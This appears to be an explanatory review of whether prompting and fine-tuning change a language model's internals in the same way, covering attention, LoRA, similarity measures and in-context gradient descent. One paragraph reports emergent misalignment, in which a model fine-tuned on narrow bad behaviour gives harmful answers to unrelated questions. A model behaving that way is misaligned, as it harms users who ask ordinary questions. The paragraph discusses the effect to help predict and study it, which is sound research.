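# Shared internal mechanisms of fine-tuning and in-context learning

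## How prompts and fine-tuning each change what a model does

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the text so far, called the prompt, and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. There are therefore two ways to get a trained model to do a new task. In in-context learning, a user puts examples or instructions into the prompt without changing the weights. In fine-tuning, a developer changes the weights by training the model further on chosen data. The two methods often produce similar behaviour, but it is harder to determine whether they also produce similar changes inside the model.

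Either prompting or fine-tuning can get a model to name capital cities. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo, Chile with Santiago and France with Paris, and then ends on Egypt. The three pairs are demonstrations, and a capable model continues with Cairo. A developer could instead train the model on the same three pairs until it follows "Japan" with "Tokyo", and then give it "Egypt" without any demonstrations. If the training generalizes, the answer is again Cairo. Real training sets are usually much larger than three pairs. In both cases, the model must already have learned that Cairo is Egypt's capital from its original training on large amounts of text. The demonstrations and the fine-tuning only had to make it treat "Egypt" as a request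 for a capital.

### Inside a transformer block

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how they are laid out. An embedding turns each token into a vector, a stack of blocks updates that vector, and an unembedding turns the final version into a score for every possible next token. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 blocks and vectors of 12,288 numbers. A token's hidden state is its vector at a given layer.

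Take the last token of the capitals prompt, the one after which "Cairo" should come. Each block does two things to its hidden state h. First comes attention, which consists of many heads running in parallel. A head multiplies h by one matrix to get a query q, and multiplies the hidden state of every token up to that point by two further matrices to get a key k and a value v for each. It then compares the query with each key and converts the results into weights that sum to one:

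aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵣ exp(q·kᵣ/√d)

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector. The head's output is the weighted average Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, which a final matrix converts back to the width of the hidden state. If the weight on "Paris" is large, the head passes much of what the model has encoded at "Paris" to the final token.

Second comes the feed-forward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron). It multiplies the token's own vector by a large matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. It has no access to any other token. In simplified form, leaving out a normalization step, the whole block is

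u = h + attention(h and earlier tokens), then h′ = u + MLP(u)

Both parts add their output to the hidden state. At any depth, the hidden state is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. After the last block, the unembedding produces one score per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax (the same exponentiate-and-normalize step as in attention) turns the scores into probabilities.

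### Where the prompt acts

Attention is the only step that brings in information from other tokens, so the three demonstrations can affect the final token only through it. The MLP may well behave differently when the demonstrations are present, but only because it receives a different input vector.

For a single head the change has an exact form. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, write it down for prefixes, which are trained vectors placed ahead of the input, and the same algebra covers ordinary demonstrations. Let o be the head's output without the prefix. With it, for the same query, the output is

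o′ = (1 − α)o + Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ

where the sum runs over the prefix tokens, αⱼ is the attention weight on each, and α is their total. If the demonstrations take 60% of the weight, the new output is 40% of the old one plus a weighted sum of the demonstrations' values.

This formula implies that within one layer, a prefix can only push a head's output in some direction, because it shrinks the attention weights on the original tokens by the same factor and leaves their proportions unchanged. Researchers once concluded that this limit held for prefixes in general. But the next layer computes its queries and keys from hidden states that the prefix has already altered, and Wang and colleagues found that prefixes change the attention patterns of deep models considerably. They also point out that a short prefix gets a smaller share of the attention weight as the input gets longer, because both share one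 softmax. Changes to the weight matrices are not diluted in this way.

Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, measure the influence of demonstrations by running the same query with and without them and subtracting one attention output from the other at each layer. The influence disappears completely when the demonstrations are removed from the prompt, so the model has to process them with every query unless it has stored their keys and values. On a set of school mathematics problems, Woo and colleagues estimated that 1,000 tokens of demonstrations raised the computation per query about tenfold over a bare question, and 16,000 tokens about 269-fold.

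### Where fine-tuning acts

Fine-tuning changes the matrices themselves, by gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the model's output is, and the gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. One gradient step moves all the weights a small distance the other way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size. A model with a single weight w shows the arithmetic. Suppose it predicts wx, the input x is 2, the target is 6, and w starts at 1. The prediction is 2, so the error is −4. For the loss ½(wx − 6)² the gradient is the error times the input, or −8. With η = 0.1 the step takes w to 1.8 and the prediction to 3.6, which is still wrong but closer.

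Supervised fine-tuning of a language model takes pairs of an input x and a desired answer y and adjusts the weights to raise the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₍before t₎), the log-probability of each answer token given the input and the answer so far. For the pair Japan–Tokyo, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of "Tokyo". The loss falls from 4.6 to 0.7 as that probability rises from 1% to 50%. Gradients of this loss change the attention and MLP matrices in every block, and the model uses the changed matrices for every later input, whether it is a question about Egypt or a request for a poem.

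Updating every weight of a large model is expensive, and many of the experiments that compare prompts with training use a cheaper method. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a weight matrix W₀ and train only an addition to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. After training, the developer can merge BA into W₀, and the model runs as fast as before. In GPT-3, one square attention matrix has 12,288 × 12,288, or about 151 million, entries. At rank 4, B and A together have 2 × 12,288 × 4 = 98,304 entries, which is 1,536 times fewer.

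Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3 to turn questions into database queries. It scored 73.8% when they trained all its weights and 73.4% when they used LoRA at rank 1 on two attention matrices per layer. The weight change a task needs can apparently be very simple, as one would expect if training mostly redirects abilities the model already has. Hu and colleagues do not expect a small rank to work for every task, and they give tasks in a language absent from the original training as a likely exception.

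LoRA also differs from full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but falls behind once the data exceed what its small matrices can hold. LoRA also worked clearly better on the MLP matrices than on attention alone, even with about the same number of parameters. So LoRA training works best in the MLP layers, whereas a prompt enters through the attention layers. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) compared the weight matrices that the two methods produce and found very different structure in their singular values (the numbers that measure how strongly a matrix stretches each of its main directions). A similarity between prompting and LoRA may therefore not hold for full fine-tuning.

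### Tools for comparing the two

Researchers who want to compare a prompted model with a fine-tuned one rely on a few operations and measures.

The simplest operation is steering, which adds a fixed vector v to the hidden state at a chosen layer, h ← h + cv, where c sets the strength. Davidson and colleagues did this with function vectors, task representations made by summing the outputs of selected attention heads. Adding one about a third of the way up the model raised accuracy on queries without examples or instructions from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Steering resembles both prompting and fine-tuning. It leaves the weight matrices unchanged, as a prompt does, but adding the same vector at every token has the same effect as changing a bias term, a weight that a layer adds to its output and that fine-tuning could alter.

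Causal patching tests whether a particular hidden state carries the information that matters. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets out the procedure. Run the model on a clean input where the behaviour occurs, and on a corrupted input where it does not. For capitals, the corrupted prompt might have the same countries with the answers shuffled. Then repeat the corrupted run with one hidden state copied in from the clean run, and see how much of the behaviour comes back:

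recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a score, such as the gap between the model's scores for "Cairo" and a wrong answer. If the gap is 4 in the clean run, 1 in the corrupted run and 3.4 after patching, the recovery is 0.8. The same operation can copy a hidden state from a fine-tuned model into the original one. Zhao warns that a single successful patch does not show that the copied state is the only cause, and that a failed one may mean only that a second pathway does the same job or that the state does not fit the run or model it was copied into.

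Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). Two random vectors with thousands of entries almost always have a similarity near 0, so even 0.3 can indicate a real resemblance. But if all the hidden states in a model share a large common component, even unrelated ones will have a high similarity, so a raw score is hard to interpret without a baseline.

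Similarity in direction can also fail to predict behaviour. Woo and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with a correction fitted to each layer's attention output. The correction combined a fixed vector with a matrix whose contribution varies with the token. With the vector alone, the correction had a cosine similarity of 0.636 to the average change that demonstrations cause, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, scored 73.0% over 12 classification tasks. As they added the matrix piece by piece, the similarity fell to 0.438 while accuracy rose to 80.7%. The average effect of the demonstrations did not reliably indicate their effect on individual tokens.

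KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares outputs instead of hidden states. For two probability distributions P and Q over the next token it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

KL divergence is zero only when the two models give every token the same probability. If the prompted model gives Cairo 90% and the fine-tuned model gives it 80%, the divergence is 0.04, counting all other tokens as one. The divergence between the prompted model and an untouched model that gives Cairo 10% is 1.76. Swapping the two models generally changes the result, so KL divergence is a distance only in a loose sense.

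### Why a shared mechanism would matter

Even two prompts for the same task can lead a model to the same answer through different internal mechanisms. Davidson and colleagues compared demonstrations with short written instructions for the same tasks, and identified the 20 attention heads with the largest causal effect on the right answer for each kind of prompt. The two lists shared 7 heads in the Llama models with 3 billion parameters and only 4 in those with 8 billion. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a test in which copying a nearby demonstration gives one answer and applying the rule behind the whole prompt gives another. About a third of the 17 models preferred the copied answer. Accuracy on an ordinary test would not have distinguished these models from the others, because both strategies lead to the same answer there.

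Saying that prompts and fine-tuning share mechanisms can mean anything from producing similar outputs to using the same internal parts. If they do share mechanisms, a developer could put a sample of the training data into a prompt to forecast what training on it would do. This would be most valuable for predicting unintended side effects. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) studies a similar spread from examples that appear only in the prompt. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) examines how well a model's internal representations of prompts before narrow fine-tuning predict its alignment scores afterwards.

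A shared mechanism would also suggest that fine-tuning adds less than it seems to. *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that a base model with the fine-tuning examples in its prompt can approximate the fine-tuned model's outputs. But in a controlled experiment in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026), fine-tuning added an ability that prompting alone had not drawn out. The model had learned facts about a set of subjects but could not use examples in a prompt to work out which kind of fact to supply. Fine-tuning taught it to do this without teaching it any new facts about the subjects.

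Results on ordinary tasks also suggest that prompting and fine-tuning are not interchangeable. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested Gemma-2 9B on 23 reasoning tasks, with 30 examples available for each. Full fine-tuning alone averaged 52.8%, LoRA alone 59.1%, and full fine-tuning combined with examples in the prompt 68.8%. The gain does not prove that the mechanisms differ, because 30 examples may be too few for the model to learn through training what it can use immediately from a prompt.

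Fine-tuning and prompting are hard to compare fairly. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some earlier studies fine-tuned one model and prompted another of a different size, that some trained for only a single pass over the data, and that the models may already have been exposed to the test material. Its experiments use artificial formal languages to rule out this prior exposure.

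## Do prompted and fine-tuned models have the same hidden states?

Researchers who have directly compared prompted and fine-tuned models have mostly found that they resemble each other near the output but differ clearly in the middle layers. How much this matters depends on what counts as sharing a mechanism, which could mean at least four things. The two models could produce the same outputs, either the same probabilities or at least the same answers on some set of test questions. They could have the same hidden states at a chosen token and layer. They could depend on the same causally active parts, so that removing a particular attention head disrupts the behaviour in both. Or they could generalize in the same way, so that they still agree on inputs unlike anything in the prompt or the training data.

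### Why one kind of similarity does not imply another

Two networks can have the same outputs but different hidden states, or the same hidden states but different outputs. This can happen even in networks with only two hidden units, where the input is a number x and the output is a weighted sum of the units. Network A stores x in the first unit and outputs that unit's value, while network B does the same with the second unit. Both return x for every input, so they generalize identically. But their hidden states, (x, 0) and (0, x), are perpendicular, and deleting the first unit breaks only network A. Network C has the same hidden state as A and depends on the same unit, but it gives that unit a weight of −1, so its output is −x.

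Two networks can have identical hidden states and outputs but depend on different units. For example, both might store x in each of two units, with one network reading only the first unit and the other only the second. Comparing their hidden states or outputs would not reveal this difference, but deleting one of the units would.

Two models can give the same answers on a test set and still generalize differently. Suppose every five-star film review in a test set has friendly wording. A model that uses only the stars and a model that uses only the wording will give the same answers on these reviews, but different answers on a hostile review with five stars.

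Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the general case for two-layer linear networks, whose output is W₂W₁x and whose hidden state is W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the hidden states but not the output, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. For example, they chose weights for which the hidden states of a set of items form the shape of an elephant, while the network still solves its task perfectly. There is much less freedom if the weights have to be as small as possible, or if the network has to tolerate random noise in its weights, and the pattern of similarities among hidden states then reflects the task.

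A prompted model and a fine-tuned copy of it have less of this freedom than two separately trained networks. The prompt changes no weights and LoRA changes only some, so the later layers of both models process hidden states in nearly the same way, and so it is reasonable to compare their hidden states number by number.

According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), if two models have different outputs, their hidden states must differ at some layer, unless the final output layer accounts for the whole difference. But two models with the same outputs may have quite different hidden states. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that similar hidden states guarantee similar performance on every task, if "similar" is defined strictly to mean that the states preserve the same information about the entire input. This guarantee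 concerns what one could read out of the hidden states, and a model may read the same information differently, as Network C does.

Agreement in outputs is the easiest of the four to test, but it provides the least evidence about internal mechanisms. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) compared three prompted language models with simple classifiers trained on the same demonstrations, using six text-classification datasets. When the demonstrations were relevant to the query, the language models behaved much like the classifiers. On average they were closer to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new text the label of the most similar examples, than to logistic regression, though neither classifier has the internal structure of a transformer. With less relevant demonstrations, the language models did better than the classifiers, probably because they could rely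 on what they had learned in their original training.

### Early comparisons at the last token

Duan, Tang and colleagues (2023) made one of the earlier direct comparisons of hidden states in *Exploring the Relationship Between In-Context Learning and Instruction Tuning*. They used a single labelled film review in two ways with LLaMA-2 7B. In one condition, they put the review in the prompt as a demonstration. In the other, they put a written instruction before the review and trained the model on this example with LoRA for ten passes. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of this kind is called instruction tuning. They then gave both models a new review and recorded the final-layer hidden state of the last token, from which the model predicts its answer. As a baseline, they gave the untrained-on-review model the instruction and the new review without a demonstration.

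Across 30 runs with different reviews and instructions, the prompted and tuned hidden states had a similarity of about 0.9, and both had almost no similarity to the baseline. Duan and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is implicit instruction tuning.

Further tests by Duan and colleagues suggest a narrower reading. LoRA changed only attention matrices, so both models used the same unembedding, and the last token's final hidden state completely determined the output probabilities. High similarity between those states is therefore nearly the same as similarity between outputs. The similarity also stayed high when they replaced the labelled review with an example of English–Czech translation, which contains no information about how to judge a review. Reversing the label from positive to negative lowered it only slightly. Much of the similarity was therefore probably not specific to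 sentiment. It may have come from the format, since an example of almost any task indicates that a short answer should come next. Without the written instruction in the training text, the similarity was considerably lower.

They also measured the similarity across all the layers and found a U shape. In the early layers, the prompted and tuned states were similar because neither had moved far from the baseline. They became less similar in the middle layers and more similar again towards the output. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the final similarity was also high, but both states were also very similar to the baseline. The instruction alone may have been enough to specify the task for the larger model.

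Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, compared how prompted and fine-tuned models arrange their hidden states on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. They fine-tuned several open models to about the same accuracy as the original models reached with five demonstrations. At each layer, they grouped the last-token hidden states of 9,181 questions into clusters. They then measured how well the clusters matched the questions' subjects or the letters of the correct answers, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for no match and 1 for a perfect match.

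Prompting and fine-tuning changed opposite halves of the network. In Llama 3 8B, demonstrations raised the match between clusters and subjects from below 0.27 to a peak of 0.82 in the first few layers. At layer 4, more than 80% of the questions in 75 of the 77 clusters came from a single subject. Fine-tuning changed little in the first half of the model. In the second half, it produced large clusters of questions with the same answer letter. The match between clusters and answer letters was about 0.25 there, compared with less than 0.05 in the prompted model.

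Because accuracy was about the same under both methods, this is good evidence that a model can reach similar answers through differently organized hidden states. However, the clustering by subject may have arisen because the demonstrations came from a pool of five per subject, so two chemistry questions would have followed much the same text. The difference in the later layers also depended on the model. In Llama 3 70B, the match with answer letters was about 0.45 after fine-tuning and between 0.35 and 0.40 with demonstrations. Doimo and colleagues take this to mean that the two methods converge in larger and more accurate models.

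### Training a model to match its prompted activations

*IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025) compared the two methods in newer models and then tested whether the difference it found had practical consequences. The experiments used Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 models with one to four billion parameters. The prompted model read a set of demonstrations and then a query. The fine-tuned model was trained on the same demonstrations with supervised fine-tuning until the loss stopped improving, and then read the query alone.

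At each layer, Mishra and colleagues recorded the output of attention, which is added to the hidden state, rather than the hidden state itself. They computed the cosine similarity between the two models' attention outputs at the answer tokens and averaged it over tokens, queries and datasets. If fine-tuning reproduced what the demonstrations did, the similarity should have been high at every layer. It was higher near the first and last layers and low in the middle, where they expect the model to process the demonstrations as a set.

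This is close to the U shape that Duan and colleagues found across layers. The two groups still reached opposite conclusions, partly because Duan and colleagues based theirs on the final layer.

The prompted models were also better calibrated, meaning that their confidence corresponded more closely to how often they were right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin b by its share of the N answers:

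ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

A model that is 90% confident on every question and gets 70% of them right has an error of 0.20.

Mishra and colleagues then tried to close the internal gap by training. Their method, ICL Activation Alignment or IA2, needs only the examples that ordinary fine-tuning would use:

1. Take one training example as the query and put the others in the prompt as demonstrations. Let the model generate an answer, and record its attention outputs at every layer for each token of that answer.
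2. Remove the demonstrations but keep the query and the generated answer. Train LoRA matrices to reduce the squared difference between the new attention outputs and the recorded ones.
3. Starting from those weights, carry out ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers.

The table gives their accuracies for Qwen3-4B-Base with four training examples, and calibration error in parentheses where they measured it. SST2 is a standard set of film-review phrases to label as positive or negative.

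| Task | Demonstrations in prompt | Fine-tuning only | Matching only | Matching, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 85.4% (0.13) | 65.2% (0.22) | 82.7% (0.28) | 90.4% (0.06) |
| Sentiment of financial news | 63.6% (0.12) | 67.4% (0.31) | 63.1% (0.24) | 78.7% (0.16) |
| Science questions, four choices | 87.7% (0.07) | 88.3% (0.07) | 90.4% (0.09) | 91.7% (0.05) |
| True/false reasoning | 66.0% (0.07) | 52.4% (0.29) | 62.2% (0.16) | 62.4% (0.29) |
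| School mathematics | 76.4% | 70.9% | 77.4% | 73.6% |

On SST2, the fine-tuning runs with and without matching differed only in their starting weights, so the 25-point gain must come from the matching. The gain was larger with Llama-3.2-1B and eight examples, from 53.5% to 90.4%, compared with 77.0% for the prompted model. Matching did not always beat the prompt, as the true/false and mathematics rows show. The project trained more than 13,000 models, and matching followed by fine-tuning did better than fine-tuning alone in almost every comparison.

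On the four-choice science questions, the prompted and fine-tuned models differed in accuracy by less than a percentage point and had the same calibration error. But the fine-tuned model generalized better to a related set of eight-choice questions, scoring 76.5% while the prompted model scored 56.5%.

As the number of four-choice demonstrations increased, the prompted model did worse on the eight-choice questions, and so did the model trained only to match its attention outputs. This is some of the better evidence that the attention outputs encode how a prompted model generalizes, because the matched model reproduced the prompted model's failures as well as its successes. The models that received ordinary fine-tuning after matching did not get worse. Mishra and colleagues trained a smaller set of models on 2 to 16 examples of tasks with one-token answers. In those models, greater similarity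 to the prompted activations went with better calibration, but accuracy was not best at the highest similarity.

Matching the prompted model's internal activations may not always be necessary. Training a small Llama model on the prompted model's output probabilities, a form of context distillation, did almost as well as combining IA2 with fine-tuning on school mathematics (36.1% against 37.0%), but worse on SST2 (55.9% against 66.9%).

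Mishra and colleagues also compared the weight changes. For two LoRA updates of rank r, they measured the overlap as

overlap = (1/r) · ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖²

where the columns of U₁ and U₂ are perpendicular unit vectors for the directions that each update uses. The overlap is 0 if the updates share no directions and 1 if they use the same ones. Ordinary fine-tuning had almost no overlap with IA2 alone, while IA2 followed by fine-tuning shared about 39% of its directions with IA2 alone. Mishra and colleagues infer that ordinary fine-tuning has practically no way of reaching the directions that IA2 finds.

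That inference is less certain than the accuracy results. The model with the 39% overlap was fine-tuned from the IA2 weights, so it started with those directions. Two random sets of eight directions in a 2,500-dimensional space would overlap by only about 0.3%, so any two unrelated updates should have an overlap near zero. Different weights can also compute the same function, as the networks of Braun and colleagues show.

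### How far each method moves a model

In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the size of the changes that the two methods cause. They mainly wanted to know whether a language model that specializes in, say, numbers is better at predicting activity in the brain regions people use for calculation. From each of three base models, they made six experts by prompting and six by LoRA fine-tuning, one each for sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract content. All the experts then processed the texts that volunteers had heard or read in a brain scanner.

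The comparison between experts used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether inputs with similar hidden states in one model also have similar hidden states in another, ignoring any overall rotation or scaling. By this measure, the six fine-tuned experts were 1.4 to 6.8 times further apart than the six prompted ones, and the gap grew with depth.

This figure measures how far the six experts made by one method lie from each other, not how far prompted models lie from fine-tuned ones. The prompted experts could have moved in the same directions as the fine-tuned experts, only less far, and the figure would be the same. The two methods also used very different amounts of data. Each prompt was two sentences long, while the fine-tuning sets had between about 15,000 and 55,000 examples.

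Although the fine-tuned experts moved further than the prompted ones, neither group was consistently better at the brain task. With both methods, experts tended to do best in the matching brain region. As a control, Sourati and colleagues fine-tuned models on text they had rewritten in styles such as pirate English. This moved the models further apart than the expert prompts did, but it did not produce the match with brain regions.

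The two methods had similar average results but succeeded with different experts. In the datasets where people followed a story, the prompted spatial expert ranked on average 0.86 places better than chance in its own region, while the fine-tuned one ranked exactly at chance. The numerical expert did better when fine-tuned than when prompted.

An older study, *Deeper Insights Without Updates* (Yin, He and colleagues, 2024), found that demonstrations in the prompt had a larger effect than fine-tuning on the circuits (groups of attention heads and MLP layers) that models used. It compared up to 32 demonstrations with fine-tuning on 1,600 examples, in models of up to seven billion parameters. The problems had a concealed shortcut, such as an arithmetic expression in which a long term is multiplied by something that always equals zero.

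This bears on the causally active parts more directly than a similarity score does, but prompting also worked better than fine-tuning on most of these tasks. On questions about relations between several items, for example, the accuracy of Qwen1.5-7B rose from 48.0% to 98.0% with demonstrations and only to 78.8% with fine-tuning. Prompting may have changed the circuits more simply because it changed the model's behavior more. The fine-tuning was also light compared with that of Sourati and colleagues, at a single pass over 1,600 examples. The two studies give no reason to think that either method always changes a model more.

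### When attention changes and answers do not

Much of this evidence concerns attention, because that is where a prompt enters the model. He and Hu (2026), in *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, tested whether a model whose attention responds strongly to demonstrations also makes better use of them. They gave Llama-2 7B each prompt twice, once with correct demonstrations and once with the labels shuffled, and measured the distance between the last token's attention weights in the two versions. This distance can range from 0 to √2 (about 1.414). They also measured how much shuffling the labels reduced accuracy, since a model that uses the labels should do better with the correct ones.

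Before any training, the attention distance was 0.516. Ordinary fine-tuning for 5,000 steps barely changed it, whether all the weights were updated or the attention or MLP matrices were frozen. Adding a loss term that rewards a large distance raised it to 1.413, almost the maximum. On a question-answering test, the model was still no more accurate with correct labels than with shuffled ones. Over the same run, its accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions fell from 37.1% to 27.9%, where guessing would give 25%.

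The attention weights show how this could happen. Originally, a label received the most attention 58% of the time. After training the model to produce a large distance, this fell to 26%, and most of the attention went to punctuation and other words in the demonstrations. The loss rewarded the model for attending to different tokens in the two prompts, whether or not those tokens were informative.

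He and Hu produced this separation on purpose, so it is not evidence that attention measures mislead in ordinary models. The question-answering test was also a weak test, because the models with ordinary fine-tuning hardly benefited from correct labels either. On a simpler test with arbitrary labels, the model with the inflated attention distance benefited most from correct labels, scoring 35 points higher with them than with swapped ones. The original model had a 31-point advantage, and ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights reduced it to 19 points but barely changed the attention distance. The uncertainty ranges for the 31- and 19-point figures overlap slightly, but it appears that a model's use of demonstrations can weaken without much change in this attention measure.

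### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from which layers are compared. Hidden states are similar in the early layers because neither method has changed them much, and in the final layers because both models are about to give similar answers. High similarity in those layers is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The middle layers are more informative, and the results there mostly don't support a shared mechanism.

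The results also depend on which activations the researchers recorded and at which token. Duan and colleagues and Doimo and colleagues used hidden states at the last token of the prompt, while Mishra and colleagues used attention outputs at the tokens of the answer. At those answer tokens, attention in the prompted model collects information from the demonstrations, which the fine-tuned model does not have, so some difference in attention outputs is almost unavoidable. Low similarity between attention outputs shows that the two models process the input differently, but their hidden states may differ less, because a hidden state is a running sum and different additions can produce the same total.

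The amount of training data also affects the comparison. With four examples, the fine-tuned model in the SST2 experiment was 20 points less accurate than the prompted one. Its activations may have differed partly because it had not yet learned the task, rather than because it had learned it differently. Doimo and colleagues made the accuracies comparable before comparing activations and still found large differences in the smaller models, so undertraining is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

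Finally, a cosine similarity means little without a baseline. Suppose the untouched model's hidden state has length 10, and that the prompt and the fine-tuning each add a change of length 3, perpendicular to it and to each other. The cosine similarity of the two resulting states is 100/109, or about 0.92, although the two changes have nothing in common. Subtracting the baseline before comparing gives the correct answer of zero:

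similarity of changes = cos(h_prompted − h_baseline, h_tuned − h_baseline)

In 2022, Dai and colleagues subtracted the baseline in this way when they compared attention outputs to argue that in-context learning is a form of gradient descent. Duan and colleagues did not, so a shared component could explain their high scores with the 13-billion-parameter model, where all three states were similar.

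It cannot explain the result with the 7-billion-parameter model, where the baseline similarity was close to zero. The useful control there would be a model fine-tuned on a different task with the same answer format. If that model scored nearly as high, the 0.9 would reflect the format, which the translation experiment suggests is possible.

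## The claim that in-context learning is gradient descent

If a language model carried out gradient descent on its demonstrations while reading a prompt, in-context learning and fine-tuning would share a learning algorithm. Researchers have proved that, for simple problems such as fitting a straight line, some choice of weights makes a transformer perform gradient descent on examples in its prompt. Researchers have also claimed that pretrained language models learn from demonstrations in this way, but the evidence for that is weak. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) separated the two claims in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* and objected that others had treated results about what transformers can do as evidence about what language models do.

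### An attention layer that takes one gradient step

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives the simplest construction. It uses linear attention, which is ordinary attention without the softmax. A head weights each value by the dot product of its key with the query and sums the results, so the weights can be negative and need not sum to one.

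The task is linear regression. Each demonstration is an input xᵢ with a target yᵢ, and one token holds both. The goal is a matrix W that makes Wxᵢ close to yᵢ, and the loss over N demonstrations is the squared error

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

Starting from W₀, one gradient step of size η changes the matrix by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

and therefore changes the prediction for a query x by

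ΔWx = −(η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ·x)

This already has the form of linear attention, because each term is a vector from one demonstration multiplied by a dot product with the query. The weights follow directly:

1. The key and query matrices copy the x part of a token and ignore the y part, so the dot product of key and query is xᵢ·x.
2. The value matrix computes the prediction error W₀xᵢ − yᵢ.
3. The output matrix multiplies the sum by η/N, and the layer adds the result to the y part of the token.
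4. The query token starts with −W₀x in its y part. The layer adds −ΔWx, and a final multiplication by −1 gives the new prediction, W₀x + ΔWx.

Suppose the demonstrations are (1, 3) and (2, 6), which fit the rule y = 3x, and the query is x = 4. With W₀ = 0 and η = 0.2, gradient descent gives W = 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5 and predicts 6. In the attention layer, the two values are −3 and −6, and the dot products with the query are 4 and 8. The weighted sum is −60, multiplying by η/N = 0.1 gives −6, and reversing the sign gives 6 again.

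The layer also reduces the demonstrations' targets from 3 and 6 to 1.5 and 3, which are the errors that remain when W = 1.5. A second identical layer fits these errors and raises the prediction to 9, just as a second gradient step would. More layers bring it closer to the correct answer of 12. The transformer's own weights stay fixed throughout, and W exists only implicitly in the numbers that the layers pass on.

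### What transformers learn when trained on regression

Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear attention layer on randomly generated regression problems and found that it learned this solution by itself. Its loss equalled that of one gradient step with the best step size, and both methods got worse in the same way on inputs outside the training range. After a correction for scale, the learned weights were so close to the constructed ones that averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged. This match between the weights is much stronger evidence than similar outputs would be. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that the construction minimizes the training loss for a single layer of this kind.

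Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent. They matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps, which speeds up learning in directions where plain gradient descent is slow. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a related proof by Ahn and colleagues that a linear transformer, at its optimum, takes a step of preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales each direction before moving. Zhao points out that the training distribution therefore shapes the algorithm, since the best rescaling depends on the inputs the model usually saw in training.

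The match was weaker with ordinary softmax attention. A single softmax head could not reproduce one gradient step, but two heads could come close by subtracting one output from the other. For small z, exp(z) is about 1 + z, and the subtraction removes the constant. When inputs and targets arrived as separate tokens, as words and labels do in a prompt, a two-layer model performed only one gradient step, apparently using its first layer to copy each target next to its input.

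In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved that a standard transformer, with softmax and MLPs, can take a gradient step on one demonstration in a fixed number of layers. With a wider hidden state, a fixed number of layers can also carry out one update of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights.

The models that Akyürek and colleagues trained seemed to use different methods depending on how many layers they had. The predictions of one-layer models were closest to those of a single gradient step, though not very close. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to ordinary least squares, the exact best fit. The deepest models could still be using gradient descent, because a long run of it from zero ends at the same least-squares solution and so gives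 the same predictions.

Akyürek and colleagues also looked for intermediate results in the hidden states. A small network trained on those states could recover the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ from around layer 7 and the fitted weights from around layer 12. But both gradient descent and least squares use that sum, so finding it does not show which one the model used. The model also stored these quantities in a nonlinear form, unlike the constructions in the proofs, so it probably did not follow either construction exactly.

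### Extending the claim to language models

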